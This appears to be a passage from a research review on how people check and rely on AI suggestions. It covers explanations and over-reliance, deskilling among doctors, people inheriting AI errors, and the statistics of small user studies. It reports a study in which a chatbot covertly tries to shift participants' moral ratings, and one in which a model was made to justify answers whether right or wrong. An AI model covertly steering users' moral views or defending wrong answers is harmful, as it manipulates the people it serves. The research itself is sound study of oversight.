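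Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its own answer. The list didn't help, as freelancers who received it finished with 73% correct, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the items on the lists would usefully guide a non-expert's research.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, if GPT-4 states four legal rules correctly but misapplies one, someone who looks them up will find that all four are real and may become more confident in the wrong conclusion. Offering the second batch of freelancers a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent the rise in confidence.

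Another possible explanation is that searches on the questions GPT-4 got wrong turn up misleading material, which would shift people's answers the same way even if they had never seen GPT-4's. Testing this would take a large group who researched the same questions without AI, but the study had only ten such people. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%.

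Freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answers had scores clustered around 74%, close to the 75% that anyone could get by copying those answers. Perhaps the answers helped the weaker freelancers and held the stronger ones back. Ten people are too few to be sure, but an average would hide such an effect.

### Why studies of explanations disagree

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Other experiments have found no such harm. Two experiments from 2026 look similar but reached opposite results, which differences in their designs may explain.

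In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of all the answers, compared with 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with the passages. Combining these rates with each group's accuracy gives an estimate that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the passages. The passages also made people reject more of the right answers, about 16%, compared with 9% with the article and 2% with the explanation.

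Overall accuracy hardly reflected this. It was 86% with the article, 83% with the passages and 81% with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been the most accurate of the three while still missing most of the errors. A company that compared the tools only on accuracy could therefore choose the worst one for catching mistakes.

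*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable harm from explanations. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. The AI was wrong on half the claims. People used its wrong verdicts 39% of the time when the verdict was explained, 32% when the certainty was explained and 36% when neither was.

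The most important difference between the two studies is probably access to the sources. Nearly two thirds of the participants in the second study opened both documents for every claim. In the first, people who saw the explanation couldn't open the article, so they had no way to check the explanation. This fits the earlier contrast between law-school questions and photographs of moles, because readers can check explanations of the law-school questions but most people can't check explanations of the photographs.

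The instructions differed too. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually asked a model to justify the answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected. People have good reason to accept an answer they believe an independent checker has confirmed, so part of the effect may come from the false description.

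Refusing the AI was also easier in the second study, because Warren and colleagues let people choose "more research" instead of using the verdict. People who doubted the verdict did not have to decide what was true. Choosing "more research" helps people avoid errors in an experiment, but at work someone would then have to do that research.

Even there, explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents. A little over half of those with an explanation did so, compared with 83% of those without one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation could also mislead by quoting selectively, and that readers may miss this when the documents are long.

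### What each form does to reliance

The table shows how much each form of help changed people's chance of judging correctly, in percentage points. A plus in the last column means people resisted more of the model's mistakes. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance. The figures for Irons and colleagues are estimates, and the comparison groups differ, so the rows do not form a ranking.

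| Form of help | Compared with | Model right | Model wrong | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotes | No AI | +8 | +3* | Jain and colleagues |
| Three matching passages | Full article | −7 | +7 | Irons and colleagues |
| Explanation without the source | Full article | +7 | −33 | Irons and colleagues |
| Explanation of the verdict, with sources | Verdict, certainty and sources | +3* | −4* | Warren and colleagues |
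| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | No AI | +15 | −16 | Jain and colleagues |
| Two likeliest answers | No suggestions | +17 | +5* | Xu and colleagues |
| Arguments for both answers | Conversation with the model | No clear change | Better | Recchia and colleagues |

When the model was right, evidence was the only form of assistance here that clearly helped people without showing them the model's answer. Verdicts and unchecked explanations mostly make people follow the model more, so they accept more of its right answers but also more of its wrong ones. Showing alternatives makes people less anchored to a single answer, but they still have to recognise the better one.

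Confidence figures change how much people rely on a model. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used 63% of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47% of those given with low certainty. This did not help them, because the researchers had made certainty unrelated to whether a verdict was right. A confidence figure can help people both use right answers and reject wrong ones only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it is, a company may benefit more from using it to decide which cases need a person than from showing it to the rater.

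People can also notice a model's mistake without changing their own decision. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the AI's ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound ratings, but they revised their own ratings at similar rates in both cases (21% and 17%). An expert whose own rating is already correct should keep it when the AI's suggestion is wrong, so a tool that records only revisions would miss many of the errors its users spotted.

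## Does the reviewer still judge independently?

Reviewers who work with a model still correct many of its mistakes, but they seem to look less carefully for what it missed. In some experiments, reviewers kept making the model's mistakes after researchers took it away. It is less clear whether months of use weaken a professional's skill, because one study of doctors found a loss and later ones did not. On moral questions, people move a long way towards the advice they are given, and there is no answer key for checking whether they moved in the right direction.

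Researchers can measure independent judgment only indirectly, by checking whether reviewers find problems the model did not point to, how well they decide after the tool is removed, and whether they still differ from each other for reasons of their own. Suppose a reviewer of the thirty flats prices ground-floor flats low because she thinks buyers worry about burglars. If she prices the same flats again next month, she will apply the discount again but probably won't repeat a typing error. A good tool would correct the typing errors and question the discount only if there were evidence against it.

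### Finding what the model missed

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 clinicians, 14 of them medical students, to label medical notes. They marked every phrase that named a symptom, drug or other clinical concept, then matched it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a medical vocabulary. Matching takes judgment, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or medical student. The software that helped them searched the vocabulary for likely matches, and was much simpler than a language model.

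In the first stage, the clinicians chose which phrases to label. Five saw no suggested labels, and six saw ten for each phrase. Another seven saw the same lists, except that the researchers had removed the right label from a quarter of the lists for harder phrases. When the software itself had missed the right label, clinicians noticed and searched further more than 80% of the time. Clinicians searched further only 73% of the time when the researchers had removed the right label, and they labelled 53% of those phrases correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. They had apparently learned which phrases the software handled well and checked those less carefully.

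In the second stage, the software also marked phrases in advance wherever the wording exactly matched an entry. Three clinicians had no marks, four had the standard ones, five also saw how confident the software was, and five had extra marks on phrases that shouldn't have been labelled. These groups add up to 17, although all 18 clinicians took part. The typical clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, though one accepted 58%. Clinicians who had the extra marks kept a third of those marks.

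The typical clinician with suggestions labelled 58% of the phrases that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Three people make a poor control group, but a comparison with the clinicians' own first-stage work points the same way. The share of such phrases they found fell by 12% on average among those who now had suggestions and rose by 4% among those who didn't. Everyone with suggestions thought the marks had made the remaining phrases easier to label. One clinician reported double-checking for unmarked parts, but the share they found had still dropped from 63% to 37%.

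The finished notes were still slightly more complete with suggestions. Of every 100 phrases that needed a label, the software had marked 76. By a rough calculation, clinicians with suggestions labeled nearly all of those 76 and about 14 of the other 24, while clinicians without suggestions labeled about 68 of the 76 and 18 of the 24. The gain of about four phrases would suit a hospital that only wants a fuller record, but all of it came from phrases that the software could find by itself.

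### Labels that train the next model

Phrases that reviewers miss do more damage when the notes are used as training data. Everyone without suggestions labelled "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. The phrase would often be unlabelled in the second group's notes, so a model trained on them could learn to ignore it. Its suggestions would then leave the phrase out, and the next reviewers would be likely to miss it too.

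*Bias in the Loop* shows which wrong suggestions reviewers are likely to miss. In its experiment, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Training data drawn from these reviews would therefore contain mostly correct digits but repeat the same misreadings of the rules.

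Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, as people tend to when rejecting takes more effort. But their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others), because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject suggestions. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so their advantage might disappear with a model that is wrong one time in twenty.

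Neither study trained a new model on the labels, so they don't show how fast such errors would build up. Ordinary quality checks might not reveal these errors. *Bias in the Loop* warns that agreement between two labelers, a common check, can overstate quality when both have seen the same suggestion.

The problem applies to any panel of reviewers. If their errors are equally large and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n opinions removes only as much error as averaging this many independent ones:

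n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reviewers are equivalent to about five independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, and to fewer than two at 0.5. A shared suggestion may still make each reviewer more accurate, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

### Repeating the errors of a model that has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people pick up a model's errors. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells.

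The first experiment had 169 students judge samples, including ten on which the AI was wrong. Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of those ten, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 online participants, added a second phase in which some people lost or gained the AI's help. The table shows the share of samples people misjudged among those on which the AI was wrong.

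| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Practising alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they started using the AI.

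Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have been slow to start paying attention again, or they may have learned the AI's rule. Their results for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the second. The instructions gave no answer for these samples, yet people who had used the AI leaned towards the category it had wrongly given to similar ones. Inattention alone would not explain that preference. Error rates also varied a lot between people, so the averages probably combine some who adopted the AI's rule with others who ignored it.

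The second phase came straight after the first, although Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term. The participants knew only what one line of instructions told them about the disease, so an AI that was usually right may have looked like the better authority. A pathologist with years of training has more knowledge to weigh against the AI's advice.

The same researchers found the effect again in three later experiments with the same task, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced the carry-over more than telling them it was right 80% of the time, and a general warning about AI errors also helped. But people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had the warning and no AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*,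 by a different group, also found that people who repeatedly used a biased AI became more biased themselves.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out possible growths on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

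In The Hospitalist, the researchers argue that the drop reflects a real change in behaviour, because it appeared in several centres and among most doctors. They were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could also produce that pattern, since a centre that does unusually well for three months will tend to fall back afterwards.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He doubted that anyone with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. And nobody had assigned patients to the software at random, so if doctors tended to use it on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found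 fewer in the rest.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
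|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate was measurably different afterwards. For the experienced doctors, though, the data are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software didn't help these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning and might have been expected to improve anyway, as the unaided fact-checkers did with practice, so their unchanged rate could hide a loss.

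Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss that disappears once doctors stop using the software would be more like a habit of waiting for its signal than a loss of skill.

Two other studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 endoscopists. Those who already found many adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies without the software, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues note that people may improve over three years whatever tools they use. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues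 (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

### Advice on moral questions

A second examination can show that a doctor overlooked a growth, but moral judgments have no such check. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley and save five others. They ran the experiment in May 2023 with answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. Later versions of ChatGPT decline to take sides on this dilemma.

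Each of the 1,269 participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some read only the recommendation, while others also read ChatGPT's argument for it. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The table shows how many then judged that pushing the stranger was right.

| Source of the advice | Advice in favour | Advice against |
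|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Even in the first row, where the gap is smallest, the verdicts of at least 43% of people must have depended on which answer they read. ChatGPT had argued both ways when the researchers reworded the question, so its advice was very poor evidence of what is right. But participants saw only one answer, so they couldn't know it had argued both ways.

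The arguments made no measurable difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find a dilemma unpleasant, take advice as a way out of it, and justify the choice afterwards. People who had followed the advice found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than from a moral adviser, although the words were the same.

The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have said alone. It also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall the advice and its source. That probably made the effect look larger, since people who ignored the advice were more likely to forget it. Participants also hadn't recorded a decision beforehand, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

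*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did record people's judgments before a chatbot tried to change them. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and quietly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. The other four were about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs.

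Among the 26 people who had given low ratings and returned for the follow-up, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among all 47 people who returned, the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Average ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations.

But extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, even without persuasion. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. The average for the neutral condition would not reveal it, because high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore compared persuaded and neutral ratings separately for high and low starting ratings. The persuaded ratings had still moved more straight after the conversations, which is fair evidence of an immediate effect.

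The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, high ratings that the chatbot had never discussed also fell. To show lasting persuasion, the researchers would have to compare the total change since the first rating between discussed and undiscussed ratings, but they compared only the change after the conversations. Their claim that the effect grew stronger is also doubtful, since the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the chat.

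The neutral conversations also can't show whether any discussion of the act, even a balanced one, would have influenced people. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. Asking them directly would have been a better test.

### What do people want from an adviser?

People don't always prefer advice that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for work. Three AI advisers commented on each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because attending shows care. Another recommended it because keeping commitments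 is good for one's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend over the years means not wearing oneself out.

People were asked which adviser they would consult on a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but made the opposite recommendation. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about.

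A simpler possibility is that the "opposite" recommendation was sometimes the one a participant favoured. Participants never said what they would do in these dilemmas, so the researchers inferred it from the questionnaire. The study also measured which adviser people chose, not whether advice changed their minds.

The preference for an opposing recommendation disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks. People also became less willing to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew, refusing all three 12% of the time for a consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. They apparently distinguished hearing an argument from handing over the decision, although participants in the bridge experiment had changed their judgments a lot after a recommendation given without reasons.

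### Improvement without a right answer

Studies can still test whether a revision makes a moral judgment better or worse in some respects. Consistency is the easiest to measure. Someone who condemns the manager on Monday and excuses the same act on Friday, having learned nothing new, has made at least one mistake by their own standards. Researchers can repeat cases, shuffle their order or change an irrelevant detail, and count how often the verdict changes. A tool that reduced those changes would have removed some noise. But a reviewer can be consistent and still judge badly, for example by rating every act 5 or by always being unfair to the same people.

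A more demanding standard is whether reviewers endorse the revision on reflection. Some weeks later, they would look at the case again, read good arguments on both sides, learn where the suggestion came from, and say whether they still agreed with the change. The suggestion could still have produced their answer, particularly if people justify advice after following it. To check for this, researchers could randomly assign the verdict the tool suggests to each reviewer. If reviewers later endorsed whichever verdict the tool had suggested, their endorsement would be weak evidence of independent judgment. The evidence would be stronger if they returned to verdicts that fitted values they had stated before the experiment, regardless of what the tool had suggested.

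Agreement with a model fitted to the majority can't replace these tests. Pairs chosen by majority view helped people price flats because the majority was usually right about which flat cost more, and the listing prices could confirm it. Most people say that pushing the stranger off the bridge is wrong, so a majority model would suggest a revision to anyone who disagreed. If all the dissenters accepted, everyone would agree, even though some dissenters might have thought hard before concluding that five lives outweigh one. The Hong Kong chatbot would also have made people agree more, by pushing harsh and lenient ratings towards the middle.

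A majority model could still help choose which cases to reopen, because a reviewer with an unusual verdict may have misread the facts. The tool could prompt the reviewer to say whether they had overlooked something or really disagreed with most people, and leave the verdict alone if the disagreement was real.

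## How much can a small user study show?

A study of twenty people can show that a screen confuses its users and often indicate why they accepted or refused a suggestion. It can rarely show whether suggestions made their decisions more accurate, because its margin of error is larger than the effect most tools are likely to have. Pooling hundreds of experiments gives a more precise average, but that average mixes suggested revisions with many other ways of using AI.

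### How many decisions does a comparison need?

Suppose reviewers get 70% of yes-or-no decisions right without suggestions, and a team wants to know whether suggestions raise that to 75%. The team compares a group that sees suggestions with a group that doesn't. By convention it aims for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs this many independent decisions:

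n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 70% to 75%, n is about 1,250. An effect half that size needs about four times as many decisions.

If each person made 30 decisions, 42 people per group would seem to be enough. But one person's decisions tend to be alike, because a careful reviewer does well on most cases and a careless one badly. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 if two decisions by the same person are no more alike than decisions by two strangers, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction, which is the same as for a panel of reviewers with correlated errors. The number of decisions has to rise by a factor called the design effect, where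 m is the number of decisions per person:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, according to the same source. If each person makes 30 decisions and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so each group needs about 4,900 decisions, or 163 people.

A study with ten people per group has 300 decisions in each group, but they carry only about as much information as 77 independent decisions. The 95% interval on the difference between the groups is roughly ±14 points. If the group with suggestions scored 5 points higher, the data would be compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 19-point gain.

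Asking the same people for more decisions barely helps. Increasing the number of decisions per person from 30 to 60 raises the effective number of independent decisions from 77 to 87, and at this correlation ten people can never provide the equivalent of more than 100.

Over-reliance is even harder to measure. If 15% of suggestions are wrong, the ten people who see suggestions get only 45 wrong ones between them. If they were initially right 70% of the time, only about 32 of those 45 could cause a harmful switch. Suppose they accept 40% of the 32. With the same correlation, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

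Larger trials have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed trials in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each. A trial of that size has an interval of about ±7 points if its participants are split into two equal groups and the correlation is 0.1.

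The correlation may be lower than 0.1 in some tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged 16 vehicle listings each, and the estimated variation between people was practically zero. Their accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which is what chance alone would produce if everyone had a 70% chance of getting each listing right. Even with no correlation, a study with ten people per group making 30 decisions each would have an interval of ±7 points.

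The listings in that experiment varied much more in difficulty than the people did in skill. If people were right about an average listing 70% of the time, they would be right about a listing one standard deviation harder only about 48% of the time. This doesn't favour either group when both judge the same listings, but a result from thirty flats may partly depend on which thirty the researchers chose.

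A team can get a more precise estimate from the same people by giving each of them suggestions on some cases and not on others. A person's general ability then affects both scores equally and cancels out. If the suggestions help everyone by the same amount, twenty people who each make 15 decisions with suggestions and 15 without give an interval of about ±7 points, half as wide as if they were split into two groups of ten. But what people learn with help can carry over into the decisions they make without it.

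### Forty students looking for a flat

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) shows both the benefit and the drawback. In the study, 40 students searched a university's housing list. Each student told the program what they wanted, such as a rent below 600 Swiss francs, and refined those preferences after seeing some flats. The plain version of the program showed the six best matches, while the other showed three matches and three suggestions, flats that would become the best choice if the student cared about something they hadn't yet mentioned.

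Each student used one version to choose a flat, then used the other version and could change their choice. Finally, they examined all 100 flats and named the one they liked best. A choice counted as accurate if it was that flat.

| | Accuracy after first version | Accuracy after second version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version, then suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| Suggestions, then plain version | 72% | 67% |

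The size of the second group is uncertain. The first had 20 students, so 9 and then 16 were accurate. The second should also have had 20, but no whole number out of 20 gives 72% or 67%. Both percentages fit a group of 18, with 13 and then 12 accurate. The average number of preferences these students stated with suggestions (5.44) also fits 18 but not 20, while their average number of search rounds fits 20 but not 18. Two students' results are probably missing from some of the figures.

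The simplest comparison uses only the first version each student tried, so nothing could carry over from an earlier one. Accuracy was 27 points higher with suggestions (95% interval about −3 to +57). This result is compatible both with no benefit and with suggestions more than doubling accuracy.

Swapping the versions helps measure the effect of the second search. Let t be the effect of the suggestions and s the effect of searching again. The first group gained both, so t + s = 35 points. The second group searched again but lost the suggestions, so s − t = −5. Solving these gives 20 points for the suggestions and 15 for the second search. Without the second group, a reader might have credited the suggestions with all 35 points.

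This calculation assumes that the suggestions stopped affecting students when they switched to the plain version. Viappiani and colleagues doubted that, because students would remember preferences they had discovered earlier. If so, the second group was still benefiting from the suggestions, and 20 points is too low an estimate. The second group also had less room to improve, since most had already found their best flat. A group that used the plain version twice would have shown how much a second search helps.

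The published significance test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Viappiani and colleagues report p = 0.00076 for the first group, where the share of accurate students rose from 45% to 80%, an increase of seven students. Even if seven students became accurate and none became inaccurate, an exact test gives p = 0.016.

The meaning of "accurate" is also unclear when the right answer is the student's own final preference. Ten students in the first group changed their choice after seeing suggestions, and eight of them said the new one was better. The suggestions may have reminded them of things they cared about, or persuaded them to care. Average rent in this group rose from 587 to 613 francs. Viappiani and colleagues took the higher rents as a sign of satisfaction, but a student who was persuaded to choose a more expensive flat, and still preferred it at the end, would also have counted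 as accurate.

### When a small study finds something

A statistically significant result from a small study is likely to exaggerate the effect. With ten people per group and a confidence interval of ±14 points, only a difference of at least 14 points can be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, any significant gain will be at least 2.8 times the true one.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes how to calculate how much a study's significant results are likely to exaggerate the true effect, and how often they have the wrong sign. The researcher takes a plausible true effect from outside the study, combines it with the study's standard error, and calculates what would happen if the study were run many times. For a true gain of 5 points and a standard error of 7.2, the study has about an 11% chance of a significant result. The significant results overstate the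 effect by a factor of about 3.5 on average, and about one in 27 of them has the wrong sign. With 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only 12% on average.

Readers who see only the significant results can't fully rely on the confidence intervals. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that those intervals contain the true value less often than they should when power is below 50%.

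Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, think Gelman and Carlin's measures have fewer uses than researchers suppose. They prefer to report the smallest effect that could have been statistically significant, or an estimate corrected for the bias. A small team can easily calculate the first before recruiting anyone. If that effect is 14 points and nobody expects more than 5, the team should choose a different design or question.

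Many studies of software are about this small. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, found that 12 was the most common sample size in papers at CHI 2014, a leading conference on how people use computers. For papers from 2019 to 2023, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, found a median of 50 people in studies that compared groups and 28.5 in studies that compared each person with themselves. Studies with smaller samples tended to report larger effects, which they say may be due to inflated estimates and selective reporting.

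### When a small study finds nothing

A small study can easily miss a real difference, though "no significant difference" is often read as "no difference". With ten people per group, a study would probably miss a real 5-point effect, so failing to find one is very little evidence that it doesn't exist. Similarly, if people who saw a wrong number did not move significantly further towards it than a comparison group, the anchoring effect might still be large enough to matter.

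A study can show that suggestions make no important difference only if its confidence interval excludes every difference that would be important. If differences larger than 3 percentage points matter, a study in which both groups scored exactly 70% would still need about 230 people per group, each making 30 decisions, to rule them out.

*It makes you think* (2025), a study of prompts meant to restore critical thinking in people working with AI, reports the limits of its small sample unusually clearly. With 12 people per condition, it had a 47% chance of detecting an effect conventionally considered large. The effects it observed on its questionnaires were less than half the size it could reliably detect.

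Larger studies can be misread too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians how to treat patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each physician saw up to six difficult cases and received AI advice on all but one, which was chosen at random. Physicians made the best choice, as rated by five experts, 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommended treatment and 47.1% of the time when they had no advice.

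That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the estimated odds of a good decision were 1.69 times as high with the recommendation, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.58. The range excludes 1, which would mean no effect, presumably because only the p-value accounts for the multiple comparisons. The best guess is therefore that the recommendation has a useful benefit, though this needs confirming, and it would be wrong to report that the advice made no difference.

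The experiment also shows that a study can miss how people use advice if it counts only acceptances and refusals. Always following the recommendations would have given the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians chose the recommended plan more often than they would have without advice, and the increase did not differ measurably between good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid, and those plans were right much more often than plans further away.

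### What a dozen people can show

Small studies are good at finding faults in an interface. *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies* considers 3 to 20 people typically enough for that purpose. If a fault trips up a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n people will reveal it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A study of ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one person affected by a fault that affects one user in five, but only a 40% chance if the fault affects one in twenty. A single affected person is enough to prove that a fault exists. If one reviewer assumes that an unflagged flat has been checked, the designers know that the summary page can mislead people, although they don't yet know how often.

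Participants' comments can also explain results that measurements alone can't. Sivaraman and colleagues collected written comments, and seven physicians said that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". These comments suggest that advice can improve a decision by prompting another look, even if the advice is wrong. They aren't proof, since people are often mistaken about why they changed their minds, but a larger study could test this specific hypothesis.

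### Do long studies breed over-reliance?

Researchers who can't recruit many people often ask each participant to make a lot of decisions. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that this makes participants careless and so causes some of the over-reliance measured in these studies.

Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from a list of five, with a simple model's prediction on the screen. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and every block contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance during the study. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while the others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In both groups, some participants also saw the words behind the prediction highlighted.

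Over-reliance grew as the study went on. In the fitted statistical model, the share of single-session participants who agreed with the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

Short sessions did not clearly prevent over-reliance from rising. It fell slightly among people who had short sessions without highlighting, but rose among those who had short sessions with it. In comments at the end, people said it was annoying to return for so many sessions, which may be why the remedy failed. It is therefore unclear whether fatigue caused the rise, since people may also come to trust a model that is right four times in five.

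The experiment also illustrates the problem with treating one person's decisions as independent. People in the short sessions were significantly more over-reliant than the others when Zhang and colleagues analysed the results block by block, but the difference was not significant when they gave each person a single score (p = 0.21). The block-by-block analysis had 40 data points, all from the same 47 people. This problem affects the upward trend less, because the trend compares the same people early and late.

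If the trend is real, a study with 50 decisions in a row will overstate over-reliance for someone who appraises one flat a day, and may understate it for someone who checks hundreds. Collecting more decisions from each person also adds little statistical precision, so a team that can pay for a fixed number of decisions is usually better off spreading them over more people.

### What the pooled studies show

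A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Since the studies use different scales, it first has to convert their results into a common unit, often Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, M₁ and M₂, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, s, with a small correction for sample size:

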